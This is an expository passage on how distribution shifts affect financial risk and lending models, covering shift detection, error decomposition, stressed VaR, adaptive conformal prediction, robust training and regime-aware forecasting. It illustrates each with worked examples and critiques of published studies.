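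## How to tell which kind of shift has occurred

In the earlier example of a crowded trade, a shock that once lowered prices by 2.1% later lowered them by 4%. The link between shocks and prices changed when the funds crowded into the shares, but the change did not show in prices until the next shock. A change in P(y|x) can go undetected in this way because it alters outcomes, and an analyst may have only the new inputs.

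An analyst with enough new inputs can detect a change in P(x). But if P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays the same, no test that uses only inputs can detect the change. Any batch of inputs is equally probable whether or not P(y|x) has changed, so the test will raise an alarm equally often in both cases, regardless of the algorithm or the amount of input data.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit in *When to Trust a PFN* with an alarm that needs no outcomes. It monitors tabular foundation models, neural networks pretrained on millions of artificial tables to make predictions for new tables without further training. For each new batch of rows, the method briefly retrains the network's last layers to contradict its original predictions on the batch while staying accurate on some old rows with known outcomes. These aims conflict if the batch resembles the old data, so the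 method raises an alarm when they don't conflict.

The researchers created a concept shift in ten datasets by swapping the labels and leaving the inputs unchanged, which cut accuracy by between 52 and 98 percentage points. They scored the alarm by AUROC, the probability that it rates a shifted batch as more suspicious than an unshifted one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On nine datasets, the score stayed within 0.03 of its value without any shift. On the tenth, it rose from 0.57 to 0.79, but only because the sampling had slightly changed the inputs. The researchers then changed how common each label was, which also changes the mix of inputs. This time the score was at least 0.92 on seven of the ten datasets, although accuracy hardly changed.

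An assumption can sometimes make up for the missing outcomes. In the earlier warning-signal example, an analyst worked out the new share of crisis days from inputs alone by assuming that the signal behaves in this crisis as it did in previous ones. The analyst can't test that assumption with the inputs alone.

### How long the outcomes take

In markets, today's outcome becomes part of tomorrow's input, so a change in the link between inputs and outcomes soon shows up in the inputs too. If the standard deviation of the next return in the toy market doubles from x to 2x, then after about six days the observed returns are typically 100 times as probable under the new rule as under the old one. An analyst who only counts exceptions needs about 23 days to reach the same ratio, because the count ignores the sizes of all the other returns.

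A change in average returns takes far longer to detect than a change in volatility, because daily returns are noisy. Suppose a strategy's average return falls from 0.05% a day, or about 12% a year, to zero, and its daily volatility is 1%. The standard error of the average over n days is 1%/√n, so it takes 1,600 trading days, more than six years, for the drop to equal two standard errors. Daily outcomes therefore allow a quick check of a risk model but not of a model that forecasts returns.

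With loans, by contrast, even a small sample can be informative, but the outcomes arrive late. Suppose the default rate among applicants with high debts rises from 5% to 12%, as in the earlier lending example. Among 100 such loans, the lender would expect 5 defaults and get about 12, which would happen less than 1% of the time if the rate were still 5%. But if the lender counts defaults within two years, as Rajan and colleagues did, it has to wait two years for the answer and will go on lending by the old rule in the meantime. Missed payments in the first few months give an earlier hint, but to use them the lender must assume that the link between early missed payments and eventual default has not changed as well.

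### Separating old inputs from new ones

While the lender waits, it can at least check the inputs. The classifier that estimates importance weights also works as a test for covariate shift. The analyst mixes equal numbers of old and new inputs, trains the classifier on part of the mix, and measures how accurately it tells old from new in the rest. If P(x) hasn't changed, the accuracy should be close to 50%.

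In the earlier toy market, x was 4% on 5% of the old days and 50% of the new days. The best classifier labels every such day new and every other day old, so it is right about 95% of old days and 50% of new ones, or 72.5% overall. On 200 held-out days, guessing would score 50%, give or take 3.5 points, so the change is easy to detect. The classifier can also help locate the change. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) reports a test on census data in which the classifier relied most on age. The model had indeed been trained on data with too many young people.

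The classifier test is almost too sensitive for market data. Neighbouring days resemble each other, and inputs such as the dividend–price ratio drift slowly for years, so a good classifier can probably separate almost any two years. A model trained on one year won't necessarily fail in the other, because a correct model can work for any mix of inputs.

Nguyen and colleagues measured how common such false alarms are. On one census dataset, the shift in inputs made the model 9.4 points more accurate, yet 12 of the 15 existing detection methods they tried raised the alarm every time. Their own method raised no alarm there, but it almost always gave a false alarm on bank marketing data, where accuracy fell by 4.4 points, and on hospital readmission data, where accuracy rose by 2.3. They explain that accuracy depends on whether more inputs now fall where the model makes mistakes, whereas the alarm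 responds to any shift in the inputs.

### Splitting a drop in performance

Once some new outcomes are known, an analyst can estimate how much of a drop in performance each kind of shift caused. Cai and colleagues' method compares the same model's errors on old and new cases with similar inputs. It needs enough new outcomes to measure the model's errors, but fewer than training a new model would take.

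Write R_old(x) for the model's average error on old cases with input x, and R_new(x) for its average error on new cases with that input. As before, p(x) and q(x) are the old and new distributions of inputs. The comparison takes place on a shared distribution that favours inputs common in both periods:

s(x) is proportional to p(x) q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

The increase in error is then the sum of three differences:

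- average of R_old over the shared inputs, minus its average over the old inputs
- average of R_new − R_old over the shared inputs
- average of R_new over the new inputs, minus its average over the shared inputs

The middle line measures the effect of concept shift, because the inputs stay the same while the outcomes change. The other two measure the effect of changing inputs. The top line is large if familiar but difficult cases have become more common, and the bottom line is large if the model does badly on cases that were rare or absent before.

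No data come from the shared distribution, so the analyst has to create it by weighting. Let π(x) be the classifier's probability that a case with input x is new, and α the share of new cases in the pooled data. The weights are

old case: π / [(1 − α)π + α(1 − π)]

new case: (1 − π) / [(1 − α)π + α(1 − π)]

With equal numbers of old and new cases, the denominators are constant, so the weights are proportional to π for old cases and 1 − π for new ones. Each case counts more the more it resembles cases in the other sample. When the two samples are of similar size, these weights can't become very large, unlike the importance weight of 50 in the earlier example.

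Suppose both changes from the lending example happen at once. The share of applicants with high debts rises from 10% to 50%, and default rates rise from 1% to 2% for low debts and from 5% to 12% for high debts. The lender approves everyone, in effect predicting that nobody will default, so its error rate is the default rate. For 100 old and 100 new applicants, the weights are:

| | Old applicants | New applicants | Probability of being new (π) | Old applicants after weighting | New applicants after weighting |
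|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 90 | 50 | 0.357 | 32.1 | 32.1 |
| High debt | 10 | 50 | 0.833 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

The two weighted groups now have the same mix, about 79% low debts and 21% high debts, so any remaining difference in their error rates comes from the changed link.

| Mix of applicants | Default rates | Error rate | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 1.40% | |
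| Shared | Old | 1.82% | 0.42 points (inputs) |
| Shared | New | 4.06% | 2.24 points (changed link) |
| New | New | 7.00% | 2.94 points (inputs) |

The changed link accounts for 2.24 of the 5.60 points, or 40%. This percentage is partly a convention, because the analyst has to decide how to divide the effect of the two changes occurring together. Either change alone would have raised the error rate by 1.6 points, but together they raised it by 5.6, so 2.4 points arose only because both happened. A comparison on the old mix of applicants would assign 1.6 points (29%) to the changed link, and one on the new mix would assign 4.0 points (71%). *Why Did the Model Fail?* treats the problem as a cooperative game, in which players divide what they earned together. The usual solution, the Shapley value, averages each change's contribution over the orders in which the changes could have happened, and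 here it would assign half of the increase to each.

Cai and colleagues report that other definitions of the shared distribution led to similar conclusions. In the lending example, making s(x) proportional to the smaller of p(x) and q(x) assigns 2.0 points to the changed link instead of 2.24. The 40% is therefore reasonably stable among definitions that compromise between the old and new mixes, but a difference between, say, 45% and 55% may not mean much.

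The method also can't test whether the link between inputs and outcomes has changed where the old data contain no cases. An input that occurs only in the new data gets a weight of zero, and any error there counts as an effect of changing inputs, even if the market's behaviour has changed too. Most of the SPY inputs that Appiah and colleagues checked for March 2020 occurred only in the new data. On data like these, the decomposition would probably attribute most of the error to changing inputs.

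Cai and colleagues tested the method on shifts they had designed. They trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia, leaving education out of the inputs, and used it in Maryland. People in Maryland tend to be better educated, so people with the same remaining inputs had different chances of having a job in the two states. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, and the method correctly attributed much of the drop to a changed link between the inputs and employment. A new model that included education reached 70% in Maryland. In a second test, they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to the whole population, and the method attributed the drop to unfamiliar inputs.

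The result depends on how the analyst describes the inputs. Cai and colleagues also studied neural networks that classify land use from satellite images, using each network's internal features in place of x. For a network trained in the ordinary way, the change in features caused most of the drop in performance. Another network had learned features whose distribution was similar in the old and new images. The change in features hurt its performance less, but the link between features and outcomes changed so much that it performed no better than the first network.

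### Which kind does more damage

In 2023, Liu, Wang and colleagues used this decomposition in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* to compare how much each kind of shift hurts model performance on real data. They trained 22 kinds of model, in more than 86,000 configurations, on five datasets of US census and traffic records, then tested them on data from another place or year. In one task, models trained to predict which people in California earn more than $50,000 were tested on people in Puerto Rico.

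They concluded that changes in P(y|x) usually cause most of the drop in accuracy, but they give two figures for how often. In the introduction, they say the drop was "primarily attributed" to such changes in 80% of the pairs of places or years where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, but they don't define the phrase. In the main text, they report that changes in P(y|x) caused more than half of the drop in 87.2% of these pairs and more than 60% of it in 70.2%. The 87.2% figure is easier to interpret than the 80% figure because its threshold is explicit.

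Both passages give 169 as the number of pairs with large drops, which is probably a mistake. The six real shifts in the study have 50, 50, 50, 13, 3 and 3 possible targets. These add up to 169, so that looks like the total number of pairs. One of those pairs, public health insurance in New York in 2010 and 2017, had a drop of only 6.4 points in the study's example. It is also impossible for a whole number of pairs out of 169 to come to 87.2%. The conclusion may well be right, but it probably rests on fewer pairs.

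The table shows the seven examples that Liu and colleagues examined most closely. R² measures how well a straight line predicts a model's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on the old data, across all the models they trained.

| Task | Old data → new data | Accuracy drop (points) | Share of drop from changed P(y|x) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
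| Moving house | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Length of taxi rides | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severity of road accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Mostly young → mostly older (artificial) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

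Earlier research had found that, across models, accuracy on new data rises nearly linearly with accuracy on old data. That held for the two shifts in the table that mainly affected the inputs. Under covariate shift, the link between inputs and outcomes stays the same, so a model that has learned it better tends to do better in both periods. Under concept shift, the link changes, and learning the old one more precisely can be a disadvantage. In the lending example, before the change, a careless model that always forecasts 8% for applicants with high debts is less accurate than one that forecasts 5%, but it is more accurate afterwards.

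The pattern is loose. The taxi data had the largest share of damage from a changed link but a middling R², while the accident data had a smaller share and an R² close to zero. The researchers also chose the examples to cover a wide range of shifts, so the average across them isn't representative.

These results are weaker evidence about crises than the headline figure suggests, because nearly all the pairs compare different places. In the table's one real comparison over time, a changed link between inputs and outcomes accounted for only 13% of the drop, and Liu and colleagues note that changes in inputs were prominent only in such comparisons. But New York had nothing like a financial crisis between 2010 and 2017, so that comparison isn't a good guide to 2008 or 2020 either.

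### Why images and text may differ

Liu and colleagues suggest that P(y|x) often changes in tabular data because tables omit variables that affect the outcome. Two people with the same recorded age, education and job may earn different amounts for reasons the census doesn't record, and those reasons differ between places. But a photograph of a cat contains almost everything a person needs to label it, so the label should be the same anywhere unless the labellers make mistakes. They offer this as a conjecture, since all their data were tables.

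One of their experiments supports this. Adding each person's English proficiency to the inputs shrank the accuracy drop between California and Puerto Rico from 10.3 points to 2.1, but it made no significant difference between California and South Dakota. Which variable is missing therefore depends on the target, and an analyst can't find it without some knowledge of the new place. Market data also have missing variables, because prices don't record funds' debts or a central bank's intentions.

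*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 kinds of model on 15 tasks and found a correlation of 0.81 between accuracy on old and new data. This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues' finding about accuracy, but both results can be right. The TableShift study pooled all the tasks, and some tasks are easier than others in any period, which by itself produces a correlation. Liu and colleagues compared models within a single task, which is closer to the situation of a bank that has to choose one model.

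Gardner and colleagues also found that accuracy on the old data, together with the change in how common each outcome was, explained 99% of the variation in accuracy on the new data. This helps explain a past failure but not forecast one, because the change in outcomes is known only after they occur. In one task, models predicted who would repay a home-equity loan, with borrowers split into two groups by an outside estimate of their risk. Models trained on one group were 22.6 points less accurate on the other, the second-largest drop among the 15 tasks.

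### Newer models on the same data

*Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) compared TabPFN v2, a tabular foundation model, with six other models on nine datasets, including some of those used above. TabPFN v2 had an average rank of 4.25 out of 7, behind two boosted-tree models, CatBoost (2.00) and XGBoost (2.25). XGBoost was more accurate than TabPFN v2 under both concept shift and covariate shift, but its lead was smaller under covariate shift. Both models did worse on the concept-shift datasets, but those were different from the covariate-shift datasets and may have been harder.

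*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine foundation models, including later versions of TabPFN, on three of Gardner and colleagues' tasks. It scored them by AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks cases by risk. Scores were 0.003 to 0.060 lower on the new data, and models that did better on the old data tended to do better on the new data. Pretraining on real tables instead of artificial ones raised the scores but did not make the models more robust.

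On the home-equity loans, AUROC fell moderately, while Gardner and colleagues had found a very large drop in accuracy with older models. The difference in measures may explain much of this gap. If defaults become much more common, a model can still rank borrowers in roughly the right order while forecasting default rates that are far too low. A lender that only wants to pick the safest applicants might notice little, but one that sets interest rates from the forecasts would lose money.

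Three datasets are too few to compare kinds of shift, and two of the nine models needed too much computation to run on the largest one. In *TAFFY*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) have since pretrained a model on artificial tables that mix data from several shifted environments. It ranked first on eleven standard sets of benchmarks, but those rankings don't measure how well a model performs under shift.

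### When errors cancel out

A model's average error can hide its failure in one state of the market. Chagas, Bento and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Regime Bias Auditing for Volatility Forecasting*, looked for such failures in forecasts of volatility over the next five trading days. They used daily data from May 2021 to March 2026 on Bitcoin, Ether and five exchange-traded funds, training the models on the first 70% of the period and testing them on the last 15%. For each asset, an algorithm used recent returns, volatility, trading volume and similar inputs to sort days into calm, intermediate and stressed states. They then calculated each model's bias in each state, which is the average amount by which its forecasts exceeded actual volatility.

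The table shows six of their models. All numbers are in percentage points of five-day volatility, which averaged about 2.6% in calm states and nearly 5% in the other states.

| Model | Typical error (RMSE) | Average bias | State with largest bias | Bias in that state (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, a neural network for sequences | 2.5 | −0.3 | Intermediate | −0.6 (−1.0 to −0.1) |
| Regression on past and implied volatility, fitted per asset | 2.5 | −0.1 | Calm | +0.4 (0.2 to 0.5) |
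| Elastic net, a regression that shrinks its coefficients | 2.6 | −0.2 | Intermediate | −0.2 (−0.8 to 0.3) |
| Plain regression on past volatility | 2.6 | +0.1 | Stressed | +0.2 (−0.4 to 0.6) |
| Random forest | 2.7 | −0.1 | Calm | +0.3 (0.0 to 0.5) |
| PatchTST, a transformer network | 3.6 | 0.0 | Calm | +1.4 (0.6 to 2.4) |

The top two models had the same typical error. But the LSTM's forecasts were too low in the intermediate state, which would leave a risk manager with too little capital, while the regression's were too high in calm markets, which would make the manager hold more than necessary. PatchTST had almost no bias on average because its forecasts were much too high in calm markets and too low elsewhere. When the researchers penalised low forecasts on the most volatile days more heavily, the plain regressions on past volatility moved up the ranking.

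Some of these biases could be luck. With 15 models and three states, about 2 of the 45 intervals should exclude zero by chance, but 11 excluded it. The tests aren't independent, since the models tend to make the same mistakes, but 11 is hard to explain by chance alone.

The audit found less about stress than its purpose suggests. Only two models had their largest bias in the stressed state, and both intervals included zero. This may be because of how the days were grouped. In the test period, the "stressed" days were slightly less volatile than the intermediate ones, partly because cryptocurrencies made up two-thirds of the intermediate group and less than half of the stressed one. Chagas and colleagues describe the states as auditing tools, not universal market conditions. A test period of about nine months also can't show how the models would perform in a crash.

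A bias in one state doesn't reveal its cause either. In the earlier toy market, the model was wrong on stressed days because a straight line couldn't fit the true link, which never changed. To tell a wrong form from concept shift, an analyst can calculate the bias in the same state on held-back data from the old period. If the model was already biased there, its form is probably wrong, and a change in how often the state occurs is enough to explain worse average performance. If the bias is new, the link has probably changed, unless the inputs within that state have moved too.

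## What each remedy can and cannot repair

If a model was already biased on stressed days in the old data, the forecaster needs a better functional form, or importance weighting if nobody can find one. If the bias appeared only with the crisis, the forecaster needs newer data or an assumption about what crises are like. The main remedies differ in which of these they supply.

| What the forecaster does | Shift it can repair | Main weakness |
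|---|---|---|
| Weights old data towards the new inputs | Covariate shift | No help if the link between inputs and outcomes has changed |
| Refits the model on recent data | Slow concept shift | Lags behind sudden changes |
| Calibrates the model to a past crisis | A return of similar conditions | Too cautious in calm markets, and the next crisis may differ |
| Moves the VaR level after every exception | Any shift, on average over a long period | Little protection in the first days |
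| Trains for the worst case in a set of distributions | Any shift inside the set | Somebody has to choose the set |
| Keeps only relationships that held in every past period | Changes in the relationships it drops | Needs a crisis among the past periods |
| Adds information about the regime | A change in the mix of regimes | Recognises a new regime late |

### Refitting on recent data

Suppose that in the toy market b, the multiple that links recent volatility to the standard deviation of the next return, jumps from 1 to 2. The analyst estimates it from the latest n days. After k days, the window contains k days under the new rule and n − k under the old one, so the estimate of b² is on average

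1 + 3k/n

when it should be 4. With a 250-day window, the estimate of b is about 1.11 after 20 days and 1.58 after 125. A shorter window catches up sooner but gives noisier estimates when nothing has changed.

| Window | Days with an exception if the rule never changes | Expected exceptions in the 60 days after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 250 days | 1.0% | 5.4 |
| 60 days | 1.2% | 2.8 |
| 20 days | 1.5% | 1.7 |
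| Correct VaR throughout | 1.0% | 0.6 |

Historical simulation has a further delay, because its VaR barely moves until several large losses have occurred.

In ordinary conditions, refitting more often improves forecasts only a little. In *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models*, Brini (2026) forecast the volatility of 50 shares, currencies and futures with Log-HAR, a standard regression that predicts the logarithm of volatility from its averages over the past day, week and month. Refitting it every 22 trading days instead of every day raised its average loss by 0.5% to 2.5%, depending on how far ahead it forecast. The coefficients evidently change slowly, and the model adapts mostly because its inputs do. But these are averages over many years, so they could hide a larger increase in loss during the few weeks when the coefficients change quickly.

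Better inputs can shorten the lag without any refitting. Chaouch and Bouchentouf (2026), in *Conditional Extreme Market Risk Forecasting from Intraday Return Curves*, forecast the next day's risk from the previous day's minute-by-minute price path, so a day that ends with a sudden sell-off can lead to a different forecast from one with the same return and a quiet close. They tested five models of 99.5% VaR on a decade of data from a fund of US value shares. In periods of stress, theirs was the only one to pass both tests for exceptions that cluster or that past information could have predicted. In calm markets it was much too cautious, and a GARCH model with an extreme-value tail had the lower average loss.

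Refitting also requires deciding which old data to keep. In *A Scalable Approach to Covariate and Concept Drift Management*, Yarabolu, Waghmare and colleagues (2024) treat the two kinds of shift in turn. They first discard the stretches of history in which the link between inputs and outcomes appears to differ from the current one, then select from the rest the batches whose inputs are closest to the new cases.

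The first step compares average gradients. The gradient for each case is the model's error multiplied by the features it used. If a model is right, its errors average zero whatever the mix of inputs, so covariate shift doesn't change the average gradient. In the earlier lending example, the model forecasts a 5% default rate for applicants with high debts. Its errors average zero on the old loans but −7 percentage points once 12% of such applicants default, so the method would drop the old loans.

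The test is less reliable when the model has the wrong form, because a change in inputs alone then changes the average error, and the method may discard data that are still valid. The method also needs outcomes from the current period, and only two are available on the third day of a crisis.

### Calibrating to a past crisis

A rolling window drops old data, so by 2006 a bank with a one-year window had no crisis in its sample. In 2009 the Basel Committee responded by adding stressed VaR to the capital rules. Banks calculate it for their current portfolio but fit the model to a 12-month period of severe stress. Later Basel rules replace both VaR figures with a single expected shortfall at the 97.5% level. Banks calibrate it to the 12 months that would have been worst for their present holdings, and the search must go back at least to 2007. For a normal distribution, the 97.5% expected shortfall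 is almost the same as the 99% VaR (2.338 standard deviations against 2.326), but for heavy-tailed distributions it is higher.

Many of the prices a bank depends on today have no history back to 2007. The rules therefore let it calculate the stressed figure on a reduced set of risk factors and scale up:

capital figure = stressed shortfall, reduced set × (current shortfall, all factors / current shortfall, reduced set)

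The ratio must be at least 1. If the stressed shortfall on the reduced set is 10% of the portfolio, and the current shortfall is 3.0% for all factors and 2.5% for the reduced set, the ratio is 1.2 and the result is 12%. This assumes that the missing factors add a fifth to losses in a crisis because they add a fifth now, which is a strong assumption about products too new to have been through a crisis.

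In the toy market, a stressed VaR based on crisis days is 9.3% every day, which is four times too high on calm days. If the next crisis has a standard deviation of 6% instead of 4%, losses exceed the stressed VaR on 6% of crisis days, compared with 35% for the calm VaR. Stressed calibration therefore gives substantial protection even when the next crisis is 50% more volatile than the last, as long as losses come from the same positions.

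Stress data record how prices moved when investors held different positions. If a trade became crowded only last year, the data include no crisis in which it was crowded, whichever 12 months are chosen. Hand-designed scenarios can also be wrong, as the Federal Reserve's were about Treasury yields in 2020.

Regulators can't easily check the choice of stress period either, because the exception count applies to a VaR based on recent data. Academic tests often leave that choice unchecked too. *Standard and stressed value at risk forecasting using dynamic Bayesian networks* (2025) made 7,286 forecasts of ten-day 99% VaR for the S&P 500. Historical simulation had three breaches, although a sound model should have had between 50 and 94. Such cautious forecasts are weak evidence of how a model performs under stress, and the data ended on 14 February 2020, days before share prices collapsed.

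### Adjusting the level after every exception

Adaptive conformal prediction makes no attempt to find out what has changed. It takes the forecasts of any model and adjusts how cautious they are according to how often they have recently failed. Write a[t] for the probability level of the VaR on day t, so that 1% means a 99% VaR. Let miss[t] be 1 if the loss exceeds the VaR that day and 0 otherwise. The update rule in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) is

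a[t+1] = a[t] + g × (target − miss[t])

where g is the step size. With a target of 1% and g at 0.005, an exception lowers the level by 0.495 percentage points, and a day without one raises it by 0.005 points. The table follows a model that still assumes a standard deviation of 1% after a crisis has raised it to 4%. The correct VaR is 9.3%.

| Day | Level | VaR | Loss | Exception? | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
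| 1 | 1.000% | 2.33% | 3% | Yes | 0.505% |
| 2 | 0.505% | 2.57% | 1% | No | 0.510% |
| 3 | 0.510% | 2.57% | 5% | Yes | 0.015% |
| 4 | 0.015% | 3.62% | None | No | 0.020% |
| 5 | 0.020% | 3.54% | 6% | Yes | −0.475% |

After two exceptions the VaR is still less than half of what it should be. After the third, the level is negative, and no finite loss has a negative probability of being exceeded, so the method sets the VaR to infinity. It takes 95 days without an exception to bring the level back to zero, and until then the bank has no usable forecast, because it can't hold infinite capital.

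The guarantee comes from adding up the updates. After T days,

a[T+1] = a[1] + g × (T × target − number of exceptions)

which rearranges to

number of exceptions − T × target = (a[1] − a[T+1]) / g

The level cannot fall below −g, because an infinite VaR rules out further exceptions, and it cannot rise above 1 + g. The right-hand side therefore stays bounded however long the method runs, and the share of days with an exception approaches the target. The proof needs no assumption about how the market behaves.

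It also limits the number of surplus exceptions to 1 + a[1]/g, which is three for g at 0.005 and 21 for g at 0.0005, but the proof allows them all to come at the start of a crisis. With the smaller step, the VaR stays finite for longer but hardly moves. A typical 20-day crisis in the toy market would bring five or six exceptions and raise it from 2.33% to about 2.44%. With a step of 0.05, a single exception makes the VaR infinite for 79 days.

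A 1% exception rate over the long run is compatible with a burst of exceptions in every crisis and almost none between crises, which is roughly the record of the banks' own models. The rule also doesn't depend on the size of the losses.

Later versions react faster. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives a method whose coverage is close to the target over any local stretch of time, as well as in the long run. Its long-run coverage matches the target exactly only if certain tuning parameters shrink towards zero, which is advisable only when the typical size of the shifts stays the same. That size changes when markets go from years of calm into a crisis. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) changes how the prediction sets are built and keeps the long-run guarantee, because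 the proof depends only on the sequence of hits and misses. The guarantee would therefore also hold for a forecaster that ignored the market.

*Can Foundation Models Manage Risk?* (Jheng, Tak and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler variant, which shifts the model's 99% VaR each day by the 1% quantile of the model's errors over the past 250 days. This amounts to historical simulation applied to the errors. The forecasts came from three time-series foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on many series that can forecast a new one without further training. The data were ten share indices and exchange rates from central and eastern Europe, from 2018 to 2025.

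In the crises of early 2020 and early 2022, every model had more exceptions than usual, but the adjusted models recovered faster than the traditional ones, within days of the first cluster of exceptions. Jheng and colleagues also conclude that the adjustment improves coverage overall, but their exception rates only partly support this.

| Model | Average exception rate, unadjusted | Range over the ten series | Average exception rate, adjusted | Range over the ten series |
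|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.1% | 0.5–2.5% | 1.6% | 0.6–3.6% |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 1.4% | 0.7–2.3% | 1.6% | 1.4–2.0% |
| Moirai 2.0 | 1.5% | 0.8–4.0% | 1.4% | 1.3–1.6% |

The target rate is 1%. The adjustment made TimesFM and Moirai much more consistent across series, but it moved the average rate closer to 1% only for Moirai. Chronos-2 got worse on both measures, although Jheng and colleagues rank its adjusted version first, with 96.7% of its results in the zone where Basel rules impose no penalty.

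That ranking rests on very little data. The adjusted exception rates for Chronos-2 on the currencies are 0.60%, 1.20%, 2.40% and 3.59%, which match one, two, four and six exceptions in 167 forecasts. The unadjusted rates fit 417 forecasts, 250 more, while the other two models had about 2,000. If the 417 were spread evenly over the eight years, the 167 left after the first calibration window would start in late 2022, after both crises. The data also include a one-day move of 41% in the Bulgarian lev against the dollar, which must be an error because the lev was pegged to the euro.

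### Training for the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training data. Distributionally robust training starts from a set U of distributions that the forecaster considers possible, and picks the parameters θ that

minimise the largest value of E_Q[loss(θ)] over all Q in U

Suppose a crude model assumes the same volatility every day, and U contains every mix of calm and crisis days with crises up to a chosen share. Whatever volatility the model assumes, its log loss rises with the average squared return, so the worst mix is always the one with the most crisis days. Robust training therefore gives the same answer as ordinary training on that mix.

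| Largest crisis share in the set | 99% VaR | Exceptions on calm days | Exceptions on crisis days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (the training mix) | 2.7% | 0.4% | 25% |
| 10% | 3.7% | 0.01% | 18% |
| 50% | 6.8% | Almost none | 4.5% |
| 100% | 9.3% | Almost none | 1% |

The last row is the same as stressed calibration. The choice between the rows did not depend on the data. If the model were correctly specified and had recent volatility among its inputs, all the rows would be the same, because one set of parameters would be best for every mix.

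Defining U by a mix of known regimes requires labelled crises. A common alternative is to include all distributions within some statistical distance of the training data. If the distance depends on the ratio of probabilities, as the Kullback–Leibler divergence does, the set contains only reweighted versions of the training data. Reweighting can't give any probability to a value that never occurred in training, however large the allowed distance.

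Wasserstein distance avoids this restriction. It measures how far one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other, so a set based on it can include values that nobody has observed. If calm returns have a standard deviation of 1%, a set of radius r around them (in the version based on squared distances) includes distributions with standard deviations up to 1% + r. To cover a crisis with a standard deviation of 4%, the radius has to be at least three percentage points.

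Calm data alone cannot justify a radius of three points. Statistical theory usually sets the radius to cover sampling error, so it shrinks towards zero as calm observations accumulate. Testing on held-back calm days also favours a small radius, because a larger one only adds error on those days. The forecaster has to choose the three points from knowledge of earlier crises, and it may then be simpler to fit the model to those crises.

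The set U can also include changes in the link. The lender in the earlier example breaks even at a default rate of 8%, and the old default rates were 1% for applicants with low debts and 5% for those with high debts. If U allows each rate to rise to k times its old value, the lender's policy depends on k. At k = 1.5, the worst case for high debts is 7.5%, so the lender approves everyone and loses money on applicants with high debts when their default rate turns out to be 12%. For k between 1.6 and 8, it rejects applicants with high debts and approves the rest, which is the right policy after the shift. Above 8, it rejects everyone, although the actual default rate for low debts is only 2%. The range of good values for k is wide here, but it would be much narrower if the two groups had been closer in risk or if several inputs could move at once.

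### Keeping only what stays the same

Invariant prediction looks for relationships that hold when conditions change. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen proposed a well-known version in 2016. The analyst divides the past into environments, such as different years or countries, and fits a model to each possible subset of the inputs. The method finds the subsets whose relationship to the outcome is the same in every environment and keeps only the inputs that appear in all of them. The motivation is causal, since an outcome's dependence on its direct causes should stay the same when other parts of the system change. A default model built this way would drop the borrower's postcode if postcode predicted default in some years but not in others.

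The cost is forecasting power, because some of the dropped inputs may have been useful proxies for hidden variables.

The larger problem for markets is that a relationship can hold in every calm year and fail in the first crisis. In the toy market, the straight line fitted earlier to calm days, 2x − 0.987, would come out the same in each of ten calm years, so it would pass an invariance test. On a day with x at 4%, it would still predict a variance of 7 instead of 16. The test would also miss the risk of forced selling, which leaves no trace in calm prices.

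When a crisis year is added, the best line for crisis days is 8x − 15.7, so the coefficients no longer match across years and the method rejects recent volatility, the only useful input. But the true relationship, x², never changed. The coefficients differ because the model fits a straight line to a curve, and an analyst who tried a curve would keep the input.

With little data, the test can make the opposite error and miss a real change. The two GARCH estimates from before and after the March 2020 crash had such large standard errors that each confidence interval contained the other estimate. A standard invariance test on estimates this imprecise might well fail to reject the old coefficients, even if the rule had changed.

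### Forecasters that use the regime

If a crisis changes the mix of regimes, information about the current regime should help. *Regime-Gated Residual Mixture-of-Experts for Cross-Sectional Volatility Forecasting* (Ye and Borde, 2026) compares ways of giving models this information. The models forecast five-day volatility for 1,027 US shares in 30 successive quarters from April 2018 to October 2025, and were trained for each quarter on the previous two years.

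The model has three parts. A base network is trained to forecast volatility from a share's own price history, and its parameters then stay fixed. Four small networks, the "experts", each compute a correction. A "gate" sets the weight of each correction, using the share's history and two regime variables: the market's volatility over the past 20 days and the volatility of the share's own movements.

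Forecast quality here means the rank correlation between forecast and actual volatility across shares on a given day. It averaged 0.547 for Ye and Borde's model and 0.542 for an ordinary network of about the same size.

| Test days | Number of days | Advantage in rank correlation | Compared with the full sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,890 | 0.0048 | 1 |
| Most volatile tenth of days | 189 | 0.0207 | 4.3 times |
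| COVID crisis, February to June 2020 | 104 | 0.0322 | 6.7 times |
| 2022 bear market | 251 | 0.0079 | 1.6 times |
| Within ten days of a regime change | 826 | 0.0031 | 0.6 times |

The advantage grew when volatility stayed high and shrank around regime changes, partly because the gate's input is a 20-day average. If market volatility jumps from 1% to 4%, that input should reach only about 2.2% after five days. The bottom row is a weak test of crisis onsets, though. It covers 44% of all days, so most of its regime changes must have been ordinary ups and downs.

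The regime variables also contributed little, despite the model's name. When Ye and Borde removed them from the gate, the correlation fell only from 0.5469 to 0.5466. Most of the improvement came from limiting the experts to small corrections of a fixed forecast.

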